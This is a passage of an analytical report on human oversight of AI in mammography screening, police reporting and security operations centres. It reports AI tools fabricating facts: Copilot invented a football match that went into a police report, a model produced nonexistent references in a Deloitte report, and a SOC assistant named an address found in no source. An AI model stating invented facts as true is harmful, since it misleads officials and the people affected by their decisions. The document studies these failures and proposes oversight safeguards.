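A fall in *u* lowers the overall hit rate only slightly while *a* is high. Suppose the clinic buys new mammography machines, and the software marks only 60% of cancers on their images. If the radiologist keeps working the same way, the overall hit rate falls to 0.6 × 0.925 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 67.5%, well below the 75% that the radiologist achieved alone. With these numbers, the radiologist finds fewer cancers with the software than without it once it marks fewer than 72% of them.

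So the expert's ability to catch errors matters most when the software has deteriorated, and a manager who watches only the total will not notice that this ability has declined. Lång and colleagues warn that good trial results could lead to over-reliance over time, and that any clinic adopting AI needs to monitor the software's performance. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce the method. Monitoring the software and its readers takes considerably more work than introducing it. Lång told Lund University that there is "a rather low bar to get started", since it mainly involves connecting the software to existing computer systems.

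### What carries over to inspection and security

A screening programme can do this monitoring because it learns about the cancers it missed, and it can also find out why it missed them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists could see signs of cancer in the images of 37 women (31%). The images of the other 82 showed nothing that a person could have recognised. A power station can re-examine its stored recordings in the same way, but its operators may not discover a missed crack for many years, as at Palisades.

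Real threats are so rare that a similar trial would be almost impossible outside cancer screening. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to collect 175 interval cancers, and its main result was still only just precise enough. A checkpoint that missed one weapon in every 100,000 bags would have to screen 17.5 million bags, and discover every weapon it missed, to collect as many misses.

Rarity also affects how much experience experts get with real cases. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year, as most of those in MASAI did, can expect to see about 25 cancers and learn from the biopsies whether the recalls were right. A reactor analyst may go for years without seeing a real crack. Laboratory studies are often even further from inspection conditions than screening is. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024),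 for example, radiologists read a set of mammograms in which half of the women had cancer. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cautions that nobody has yet given wrong AI suggestions to people performing medical ultrasound scans, so applying the mammography figures to ultrasonic inspection of metal is a large extrapolation.

The largest difference between MASAI and reactor inspection is the number of readers. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish screening, and MASAI removed one of them from the low-risk images. Reactor inspection has often had only one analyst, so prescreening leaves most of the data with no human reader. To rely on MASAI's results, a plant would need to have one analyst read the whole recording and a second read the parts that the software rated most suspicious. That would take more analyst time than the single full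 reading does now.

Two of the methods would be easier to copy. The MASAI researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so that they can test updated software on images whose outcomes they already know, and a plant could do the same with its recordings after every software change. An inspection company could also switch its software off for some recordings, as the Polish clinics did for some of their examinations. It could add virtual flaws to those recordings to see how well its analysts do alone.

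## Police and technical reports drafted with AI

Checking a doubtful sentence in an AI-written report means finding out where it came from, which can mean opening another document or telephoning a witness, whereas a radiologist who doubts a mark on a mammogram can look at the tissue underneath it. In October 2025, West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham, gave a safety committee a report that cited a football match that had never taken place. The force had not checked where the claim came from. Inspectors and MPs have since reconstructed who wrote, approved and relied on the report.

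### A football match that never took place

The Birmingham club Aston Villa were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council convened a safety advisory group, in which the council, the police and others advise on event safety. On 16 October the group decided that visiting supporters should get no tickets. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) names the police as the main driver of that decision. The "tipping point" for the police was their view of the disorder around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam in November 2024.

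In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) used about 200 documents and 20 interviews to trace how the police formed this view. Sir Andy Cooke was then the chief inspector of constabulary, whose office reviews the work of police forces in England and Wales.

On 1 October, a West Midlands officer discussed the Amsterdam match with Dutch commanders in an unrecorded video call. He took handwritten notes, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. He says in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that he sent the email on 9 October. The surviving accounts differ, and Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch police had said.

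On 7 October, the silver commander, who plans the police tactics for an event, gave the group an oral briefing that Cooke found broadly accurate. Two days later, the group's chair asked for clearer reasons for excluding the visitors. The gold commander, who has overall charge, replied on 10 October with a letter containing inaccurate statements about Amsterdam. According to the Home Affairs Committee, some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. The police did not repeat the letter's errors in their oral briefing on 16 October, when the group made its decision. But Cooke writes that the inaccuracies would have been in both commanders' minds when they decided to recommend the ban.

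After heavy public criticism, the chair asked the police for a written report of their evidence so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October. The silver commander prepared it, apparently with approval from the force's most senior level. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report.

| What the police wrote | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in the UK was against West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
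| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave inspectors a figure of 1,200; West Midlands records had about 2,000 |
| Over 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports record three incidents involving flags |
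| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Other people, apparently pro-Palestinian, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

The force had a process that could have caught some of these errors. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police told MPs that "information" can come from anywhere, while "intelligence" is information that somebody has assessed. By this definition, an answer from an AI system is only information. Cooke found that some material in the report had never passed through the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had not helped prepare the report.

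### What the AI got wrong and what people got wrong

Cooke attributes only the West Ham match to AI. One interviewee told inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The Home Affairs Committee, however, saw evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Because that evidence is confidential, outsiders cannot tell exactly which of the other seven errors it covers.

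At least one of them may have a more ordinary explanation. The Dutch commanders recalled telling the West Midlands officer that 5,000 police had been on duty in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team, and somebody could have attached the number to the wrong city. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called the figure a "professional assumption".

The invented match cannot have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after the group's decision. The AI-derived material in the letter of 10 October could have contributed, since the commanders knew of it before they made their recommendation, but nobody can say how much difference it made. The police also had genuine reasons to classify the actual match as high-risk, including intelligence that some local people had called on others to arm themselves.

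Cooke's main criticism is that the police showed confirmation bias, the tendency to treat new information as support for what one already believes. The police overstated the danger from Maccabi supporters and, MPs found, played down the danger to them. They asked only the Dutch police about the club's fans, although Maccabi had played elsewhere in Europe more recently. They also failed to consult local Jewish representatives before recommending the ban. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part.

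All these failings could have occurred without Copilot. But confirmation bias makes AI errors more dangerous, because people have little reason to check an answer that fits what they expect. The police could have corrected their error about the person in the canal from documents they already had. The official Dutch reports, which the force said it had used in its planning, stated that this person was a Maccabi supporter.

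### Who answered for it

*The Sunday Times* raised doubts about the report in November 2025, after asking the Dutch police about some of its contents. The force still took weeks to establish where the West Ham match had come from. On 1 December, Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that AI was involved. On 6 January 2026, he told them that the force did not use AI and that somebody had found the match through Google. Six days later, he wrote to the committee to apologise and name Copilot.

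The Home Affairs Committee concluded that he had not misled it intentionally, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. Others in the force knew by then, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". An MP said in a Commons statement, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 26th February 2026* (2026), that the force had been considering using AI at the time but had not yet authorised it. According to The JC, a Jewish newspaper, an ethics panel had asked the force about the proper use of AI a month before the ban.

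Everyone who used the report could say that someone else should have checked it. The council, which issues the ground's safety certificate, was formally responsible for the ban. The elected police and crime commissioner, who oversees the force, argued at first that the advisory group was accountable, not the police. But the group had relied on the police for its evidence, and the committee thought it had not challenged that evidence enough, even though the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record.

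The supporters had already missed the match when the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, placed "ultimate responsibility" on the chief constable and said she had no confidence in him, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has 'no confidence' in police chief* (2026). He retired two days later. The commissioner could have dismissed him but did not, and he was expected to receive his full pension, according to The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement*.

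Storey reports in *Police chief referred to watchdog days after retiring over Maccabi ban scandal* that the force referred a senior officer and a staff member over its use of AI to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the police watchdog. The Independent's *Retired chief constable referred to watchdog over Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* quotes the watchdog's director general as saying it was "incumbent on those preparing and delivering the report to ensure its veracity". That duty covers both the person who ran the search and the officers who approved and presented the text.

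In August 2026 the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A senior officer allegedly failed to ensure that the report was accurate, and Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. These three face possible findings of gross misconduct. Two other senior officers face less serious allegations, one of which concerns oversight of the report. The IOPC has made no findings yet.

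The staff member could easily have become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a document that senior officers had adopted. So far this has not happened, because the investigation also covers the staff member's superiors. The watchdog says the report of 24 October "underpinned" the ban, but Cooke dates the decision to 16 October. The difference matters for anyone blamed for the invented match, because if Cooke's date is right, the match could have helped keep the ban in place but could not have caused it.

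### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

In Birmingham, an unauthorised search result ended up in a report that officers had written. Some American police departments deliberately have AI write the first version of a report. One tool for this is Draft One, which the body-camera manufacturer Axon introduced in 2024.

1. The officer's camera uploads its recording of an incident, and software transcribes the audio.
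2. A language model turns the transcript into a narrative and leaves gaps in brackets where it needs details from the officer.
3. The officer fills the gaps and edits the text.
4. The officer confirms that the report is accurate and submits it.

This puts a human in the loop, and the officer, who was at the scene, has a better basis for checking the text than the Birmingham advisory group had. But the model works from sound, so it cannot detect a suspect silently dropping a bag behind a car. The officer has to remember the bag and notice that the draft does not mention it.

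Axon lets departments insert obvious errors into drafts, and officers must remove the errors before submitting their reports. Airports similarly test screeners with fictional threats. Removing the errors shows that an officer read the draft, but not that they compared it with the recording or their own memory.

In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, told police that they would not accept reports written with AI tools. They cited a draft that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. They worried that officers would unintentionally certify false statements, which could damage both the case and the officer's credibility in later cases.

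The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised Draft One in 2025 because it did not keep the original drafts. An Axon product manager had explained that this was deliberate because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. For example, a report might state that a man "lunged" at an officer, while the video shows him taking one step. If the officer says that the software chose the word and that they overlooked it, a defence lawyer cannot check this without the original draft, and an officer who is telling the truth cannot prove it.

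California's Senate Bill 524, which took effect in January 2026, requires police reports written wholly or partly with AI to disclose this and identify the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true. The first draft does not count as the officer's statement, but the department must keep it for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from.

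The law makes it possible to see what the officer changed. But if the officer changed nothing, comparing the draft with the final report doesn't show whether the officer read a good draft carefully or signed it without reading. To find out, a reviewer would have to compare the report with the footage, so the record of the source material matters as much as the draft.

Departments buy the software mainly to save officers' time. In a randomised trial that Adams and colleagues published in 2024, officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, wrote some reports with Draft One and others without it. Across 755 reports by 85 officers, the software did not significantly shorten the writing time. Officers may type less but spend the time they save reading and correcting the draft. If so, a department may be able to save more time only if its officers check the drafts less.

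### Why fluent text is harder to check than a flagged image

When software marks an image, the reviewer can check the mark against the image itself, though a quick look may not be enough. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible facial-recognition match. Those investigators could at least compare the two faces, but a sentence about a football match contains no evidence that the game took place, so the reader has to look it up.

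Fluent AI drafts also lack some of the usual signs of uncertainty. A colleague who is unsure of a date may add a question mark or write "about", but a language model can state an invented date as precisely as a real one. Checking for clarity and consistency will not expose the invented date, because the sentence containing it can be clear and fit the rest of the report.

In 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist in a report on the welfare compliance system that the consulting firm Deloitte had delivered to the Australian government. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and refunded the final instalment of a fee of about A$440,000. It maintained that its findings and recommendations still stood. Readers had relied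 on Deloitte to check the references, but an outsider had to do it, as *The Sunday Times* did in the Birmingham case.

Omissions are even harder to detect than false statements, which a suspicious reader may question. Nothing in the draft shows that a fact is missing, so someone who reads only the draft is in the same position as a screener under alarm-only viewing. To find an omission, the reviewer has to go through the source material, or their own notes, and ask what ought to be in the report.

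A long report multiplies the problem. Suppose a draft makes 40 factual claims, and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that the report contains at least one error is

1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55%

If an AI-drafted report contains 40 claims, one of which is wrong, and the signer checks ten at random, the chance of finding the error is 25%. Checking all 40 at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which may be longer than writing the report by hand. People who maintain widely used software have the same problem with AI-written vulnerability reports, which take far less time to generate than to check.

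The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables put robust quality checks around risk assessments that involve AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). It also recommends new guidance telling members of safety advisory groups to declare their use of AI and to treat AI-generated material as always requiring human verification. West Midlands Police has meanwhile barred AI from similar intelligence work. These are reasonable steps, but "human verification" can mean anything from reading a text once, as several senior people had already done with the Birmingham report, to tracing every sentence back to its source.

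### What a meaningful sign-off requires

The cases suggest that the person signing a report should not only read it but also check that every factual claim is linked to its original source, such as a page in a document, a time in a recording or a reading from an instrument. A link to another AI-generated summary, or to a colleague's email that repeats the claim, does not verify it. If the signer cannot find the evidence, as would have happened with the West Ham match, they should remove the claim from the report, however plausible it is.

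People should record their observations before they read the draft. Otherwise the draft can influence what they remember, and they have no independent record to compare it with. Brief notes are enough, but the organisation has to keep them. In the Birmingham case, the only handwritten record of the Dutch call disappeared before anybody disputed its contents.

Keeping the AI's first draft, and the prompt or data used to produce it, lets others find out later how an error arose. Guildford gave MPs two wrong explanations for the West Ham match. If a search record had been stored with the sentence about the match, his staff could have traced its source in minutes. An organisation could also use stored drafts to learn which kinds of error its software tends to make, so that the people who sign reports know what to check.

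Signers also need enough time to check the report's claims. An employer can estimate this time from the number of claims and how long each takes to check, and should subtract it from the time it expects the software to save. If time is short, the signer can cut the report to the claims that matter for the decision or state which parts nobody has checked.

Finally, the signer must be able to refuse without being punished by the employer, even if refusing means missing a deadline. This includes the power to delete a sentence, add a missing fact or sign only part of a report. Sterz and colleagues would call this causal power, and without it the other safeguards only record somebody else's decision.

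### A pipe inspection, step by step

Suppose an inspector uses ultrasound to measure the wall thickness of a bend in a steel pipe. The wall was 10 mm thick when new and must not become thinner than 6.5 mm. The inspector planned five readings but could take only four because a support clamp covered one point. Before opening the AI draft, the inspector writes down the four readings (9.8, 9.6, 7.1 and 9.7 mm), notes that the lowest is on the outside of the bend, and mentions the clamp.

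An AI system then produces this draft from the readings: "The inspection covered the whole bend. The wall is between 7.1 and 9.8 mm thick, above the minimum of 6.5 mm. The wear is even and has not progressed since 2023. No further action is necessary."

The text reads well, and its numbers are correct. The inspector checks it claim by claim.

| Claim in the draft | Evidence | Inspector's decision |
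|---|---|---|
| The inspection covered the whole bend | The notes mention a clamp over one of five points | Correct it |
| The wall is 7.1 to 9.8 mm thick | The instrument's log shows the same readings | Keep it, but limit it to the four measured points |
| The wear is even | Three readings are close to 10 mm and one is far lower | Replace it with "local thinning" |
| The wear has not progressed since 2023 | The 2023 report gives 8.3 mm at the thinnest point | Replace it with the measured loss |
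| No further action is necessary | This conclusion depends on the false claims above | Replace it |

The thinnest point has lost 1.2 mm in three years, or 0.4 mm a year. At that rate, it will lose the 0.6 mm it has left above the minimum in about 18 months. A plant that accepted the draft might have scheduled the next inspection for three years later.

The inspector could have found the mistake about even wear by reading the numbers carefully, but needed an older report to find the mistake about 2023 and the notes to find the missing clamp. If the plant had allowed only five minutes for the check, the inspector might have confirmed the four readings and signed.

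In the corrected version, the inspector reports measuring four of five planned points, finding local thinning on the outside of the bend, and being unable to assess the metal under the clamp. The inspector recommends removing the clamp to take the fifth reading, and remeasuring the thin point within a year. If a supervisor wants the pipe back in service that evening with a report on the whole bend, the inspector can sign for the four points and refuse to sign for the fifth. The supervisor must then decide whether to run the pipe without that reading, and sign for that decision.

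The plant keeps the original draft with the signed report. If the software wrote that wear "has not progressed" without access to the 2023 measurements, it may have made the same unsupported claim about other pipes, and the plant can search its stored drafts for it.

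## Handling alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Its analysts may have less time to resolve doubts about an AI's finding than an inspector, who can keep a suspect pipe out of service until somebody finds the older report. While an analyst checks, an attacker may be copying files and thousands of other alerts may be waiting. AI drafts reports in SOCs, as it does in inspection work, but it can also close an alert before anyone reads it or cut a computer off from the network.

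### One alert from detection to closure

Suppose an employee in the accounts department opens an email attachment at 14:02. The document starts PowerShell, a Windows tool for running typed commands, which downloads a file from an address that no computer in the company has contacted before. Security software on the employee's laptop raises an alert.

| Stage | What AI can do | What the analyst decides |
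|---|---|---|
| Detection | Compare the laptop's activity with known attacks and normal behaviour, and raise the alert | Nothing about this alert; engineers chose the rules and thresholds earlier |
| Triage | Group the alert with related ones, rank it, or close it as harmless | Whether to close or investigate it, if it reaches the queue |
| Investigation | Explain the command, look up the address, search the logs and draft a finding | Whether the evidence shows an attack, and what is missing |
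| Containment | Recommend isolating the laptop or disabling the account, or do it | Whether to approve, change or undo the action |
| Closure | Draft the final report | The verdict, and whether to sign the report |

Detection and triage are forms of prescreening. Activity that triggers no alert doesn't reach an analyst. If a PowerShell command triggers an alert but the software closes it at triage because a similar alert last month was harmless, no analyst reads the command.

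Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* that vendors increasingly market autonomous AI for security operations centres, but that there is little evidence about how practitioners use it. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for summaries and reports, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detection and incident analysis. One exception, a company with more than 150,000 employees, had automated part of its response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

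### What analysts ask a language model

The most detailed record of everyday use comes from eSentire, a company that monitors its customers' networks. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 of the company's analysts sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. About 31% of the queries were about commands, typically in the form "what does this do?". Another 22% were requests for help with writing, and 11% were about code. Only about 4% were requests for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

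Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence and context, and want to make the decision themselves. CSIRO, the Australian research agency that supported the work, likewise presents language models in its *AI cybersecurity study* as tools that strengthen analysts' autonomy.

Another explanation is that analysts had little reason to ask GPT-4 for a verdict. It had no access to the internet or to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It could explain the PowerShell command, but it could not determine whether the accounts department ran it every Friday. Analysts may also have received verdicts without asking, because the model's explanations of commands often included suspicious behaviour and suggested next steps.

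Analysts chose whether to take part, and one of them sent about 600 of the queries. The two most common tasks were the same without that analyst's queries. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the chatbot's answers were correct or improved anyone's decisions. The study is good evidence of what analysts wanted from a chatbot in 2023, when the chatbot could not investigate anything itself.

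### An assistant that investigates and drafts

More recent systems can search the logs. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the Companion, an assistant that two doctoral researchers built while working as analysts in a university's SOC. It runs on a local language model, queries the same sources as the analysts and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. Its tools are read-only, so it cannot change any system or close a ticket. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026.

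| Part of the Companion's draft | Tickets on which the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| All or some of the text | 91% |
| The verdict | 67% |
| The recommended action | 69% |

The analysts evidently did not approve everything, since they deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets, usually while keeping most of the text. They often had information that the Companion lacked. The Companion labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that can hide an attacker's traffic but that students at this university commonly used.

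Nearly all of these corrections lowered the Companion's verdict or removed an action it had recommended. Analysts raised its verdict on only two tickets, both from uncertain to malicious, and never added an action. The published counts also imply that they accepted all 38 of its benign verdicts. Those alerts may all have been harmless, but nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets. The study therefore shows that analysts can correct an overcautious assistant, but not whether they would notice an attack that it had dismissed.

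Analysts rarely used the Companion until they could check its evidence quickly. In the first four weeks they ran only three tickets through it, and one analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. Use rose sharply after the researchers had the software attach a screenshot of each web page it consulted. The language model handled only text and could not have produced the images, so a screenshot showed that the result was real.

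A screenshot proves what a lookup returned, but not that the Companion made every lookup it should have. Reviewers face the same difficulty in finding omissions in AI-drafted police reports. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using language models for triage and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete evidence gathering. Asking a model to review its own work in the same conversation sometimes introduced new errors. The paper's own system uses a separate review and requires stronger evidence before it closes an alert. Its developers report that it cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%, but they measured this on replayed public data and still recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

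The screenshots did not cover every claim in the draft. On one ticket, the Companion named a suspicious web address that was not in the alert or any search result. The analyst discovered this only by asking where the address had come from.

### Analysts who received wrong verdicts

Testing whether analysts notice a dismissed attack requires giving them one. Bono (2025) did this in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* for Microsoft, which sells the agent he tested. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into revealing passwords or opening harmful files.

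Bono recruited 167 professional analysts to judge 25 emails each. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI agent's verdicts and explanations, and a third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that AI was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono put two false verdicts in each analyst's set. One harmless email was marked "malicious" and one malicious email was marked "not malicious", supported by a plausible explanation. Only the second group saw the verdicts.

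| Email | Agent's verdict | Wrong answers with the verdict shown | Wrong answers without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Correct | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Correct | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Wrong | 46% | 17% |

When the agent correctly cleared an email, it spared analysts many false alarms, but when it wrongly cleared a malicious one, they missed it nearly three times as often. The differences for emails that the agent called malicious were not statistically significant, which Bono takes as evidence that analysts do not rubber-stamp such verdicts. The analysts were most vulnerable when the software raised no alarm, like the baggage screeners who missed most of the unmarked bombs.

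Bono sees little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because analysts tend to agree with its clearances anyway. The product already uses this alarm-only viewing, closing the emails that it judges harmless.

His own figures suggest that reading the cleared emails helps more than he allows. At the 80% detection rate he built into the experiment, analysts who see only flagged emails find 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, of the malicious ones. If they also read the cleared emails, they find 54% of those the agent missed, which brings the total to 81%. Analysts without AI found 79%. If the agent detected 95%, reading the cleared emails would add less than 3 percentage points, and analysts would have to read 25 emails instead of about five. Whether the extra reading is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent's actual detection rate in the organisation that uses it.

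Microsoft's headline result is that analysts using its AI agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, but this assumes that the agent makes no errors. The factor falls to 3.1 if the agent catches 80% of malicious emails, one in five of its flags is a false alarm, and the queue contains more malicious emails. Most of the gain came from analysts not reading the emails that the agent had cleared. Both figures are Microsoft's claims about its own product, and they come from an experiment in which each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email.

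Professionals might check more carefully when they are personally accountable for the verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary in strength with the task, the interface and accountability. In Bono's experiment, a missed email could cost an analyst part of a bonus, whereas at work it could let an attacker into the company. But analysts at work also have months to get used to a tool that is usually right. By the end, one regular user of the Companion said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

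Thurner and colleagues' interviewees rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks the researchers put to them, ahead of invented information. The head of security at one organisation said his worries had shifted "from chasing ghosts to missed attacks". A few interviewees admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. A SOC manager at another organisation feared that skipping reviews would become a habit, until the software was making decisions that nobody had assigned to it.

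Most of the interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This would help only if people had time to check.

### Forty-three seconds per alert

Suppose a SOC has eight analysts with six productive hours each and receives 4,000 alerts a day. If a person must approve every decision the AI makes, the time available for each alert is

8 × 6 × 3,600 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 43 seconds

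An analyst can read the AI's summary of the PowerShell alert and click "approve" in 43 seconds. It takes longer to find out who owns the laptop, what the downloaded file did and whether other computers contacted the same address. In the university SOC, the median time from opening a ticket in the Companion to closing it was 11.5 minutes, which overstates the work involved because it includes interruptions. The fastest of the three regular users had a median of 7.6 minutes. At that speed, the eight analysts could handle about 380 of the 4,000 daily alerts, and handling all of them would take 84 analysts.

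A manager who requires analysts to approve every alert will get 4,000 approvals a day, but the human oversight will be only nominal. After a missed attack, the log will identify the analyst who clicked "approve". That analyst is then in the "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent.

It would be more honest to let the software close most alerts under a rule that somebody has approved, and to give analysts enough time for the rest. They could then investigate perhaps 300 alerts a day properly and spend the remaining hours checking what the software closed.

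### How many closed alerts to check

Suppose the software closes 3,700 alerts a day and is wrong about 1 in 1,000 of them. If analysts check a random sample of n closed alerts, the chance that the sample contains at least one error is

1 − 0.999^n

Analysts have to check about 3,000 of the alerts the software has closed for a 95% chance that these include at least one closed wrongly. At 7.6 minutes per alert and 75 alerts a day, this takes 40 days. By then the software will have closed 148,000 alerts, about 148 of them wrongly, and the analysts can expect to have checked three of those 148.

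Reviewers also have to recognise the errors. If they miss 46% of wrongly closed alerts, as the analysts in Bono's study did when they saw the agent's verdict, they need a sample of about 5,500. If they miss 17%, as the analysts without AI did, about 3,600 is enough. These numbers are rough because phishing emails are only one kind of alert, but the difference is a good reason why a SOC should hide the software's verdict from reviewers.

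Because real attacks are rare, software with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 may still miss many of them. If 10 of the 4,000 daily alerts are real attacks, 3.7 wrong closures a day mean that the software misses more than a third of the attacks. Software that closed every alert without examining it would agree with a perfect analyst 99.75% of the time. A vendor's claim of 99% agreement with human analysts is therefore almost no evidence of how many attacks the software misses. In its guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's government agency for cyber security advice, tells organisations that vendor claims and demonstrations are not enough. It asks them to test AI tools in their own environment, including with noisy data and malicious activity, and to keep monitoring them afterwards.

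A SOC can get more from its checks by sampling more heavily from alerts where an error would do the most harm, such as those about administrators' accounts. It still needs a random sample of the rest to estimate the overall error rate. Staff can also stage harmless imitation attacks and see whether the software closes the resulting alerts, a form of seeded testing. When analysts discover a real intrusion, they can search the closed alerts for earlier signs of it, which takes little effort and covers the alerts where errors are most likely.

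### Dividing authority by action

Besides closing alerts, the software can help contain threats, and a SOC has to decide which containment actions it may take by itself. The most important considerations are whether staff can undo the action, how much damage it does if the alert was false, and what an attacker can do while the action awaits approval.

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Damage if the alert was false | Cost of delay | Reasonable authority |
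|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enriching an alert with logs and lookups | Nothing to undo | Little, if no confidential data leaves the organisation | Slower investigation | The software acts alone |
| Isolating a laptop | Yes, within minutes | One person loses network access | The attacker may reach other computers | The software acts under an approved rule and notifies an analyst |
| Disabling an account | Yes, but not the work missed meanwhile | One person is locked out, or a service stops if it depends on the account | The attacker may read email and log in elsewhere | The software for ordinary accounts, an analyst for administrators and services |
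| Shutting down a production server | Only slowly, perhaps with lost data | Customers lose the service | The attack may spread or destroy data | A named manager, on an analyst's advice |

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance leads to a similar division. The Directorate asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" and limits autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". These two requirements are compatible if approving an automated response in advance counts as the human approval for low-impact actions. Otherwise, they seem to conflict over actions such as isolating a laptop, which changes the state of a system.

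Some designers build the division between automated and human decisions into their software. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes a system that can end a login session by itself but needs human authorisation to wipe data or destroy a credential. It attaches a script for undoing each proposed action to the analyst's ticket. It also simulates containment measures on a copy of the network before applying them. The simulation might show that isolating a certain machine would cut off the company's only DNS server, which computers need to find websites and each other by name. *AgentSOC* (2026) sorts actions by their likely effect on the business and sends the high-impact ones to analysts. Considering both reversibility and business impact is safer than considering either alone. For example, staff can end a payment server outage by restarting the server, but that does not recover the sales lost in the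 meantime.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends on which staff are on duty. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that accidentally locking an account is not a serious problem, because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Another analyst thought automated action was too risky. Both could be right, since a day without access is a nuisance for an accounts clerk but dangerous for a doctor who needs patient records. Some organisations deliberately make restoring access slow. *Beyond Zero* (2026) describes a scheme in which users can lift some restrictions by passing an identity check, while others remain until the security team has investigated, which may include interviewing the user and their manager.

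A simple calculation shows why the software can reasonably isolate a laptop on weak evidence. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, W the cost of acting on a false alert, and D the damage that a real attacker does while the SOC waits for approval. Immediate action has the lower expected cost if p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, or

p > W ÷ (W + D)

If isolating a laptop needlessly costs €100 in lost work and a half-hour delay in a real attack costs €4,900, isolation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 2%. If needlessly shutting down a server costs €90,000 and the delay costs €30,000, the threshold is 75%. The cost of delay is the hardest number to estimate. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes that an AI agent justify its choice of containment by stating, among other things, what is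 likely to happen if nobody acts. An analyst can then challenge that prediction as well as the verdict.

The formula treats every alert separately, so it ignores the combined effect of isolating many computers. At a 2% threshold, up to 49 of every 50 isolated laptops may be harmless, and a faulty update that triggers 500 alerts could cut off most of an office. An attacker could also trigger alerts on purpose to make the company isolate its own computers. The rule therefore needs a limit on how many computers the software may isolate in an hour.

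### The argument from attackers' speed

Supporters of automated response argue that prior approval is too slow even for more serious actions. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers use AI to find weaknesses and exploit them faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond. If an attacker can copy the accounts department's files within two minutes of the download at 14:02, approval at 14:20 comes too late to stop the copying. The agency expects AI to run several responses in parallel at machine speed during concurrent incidents, with humans overseeing the high-impact decisions.

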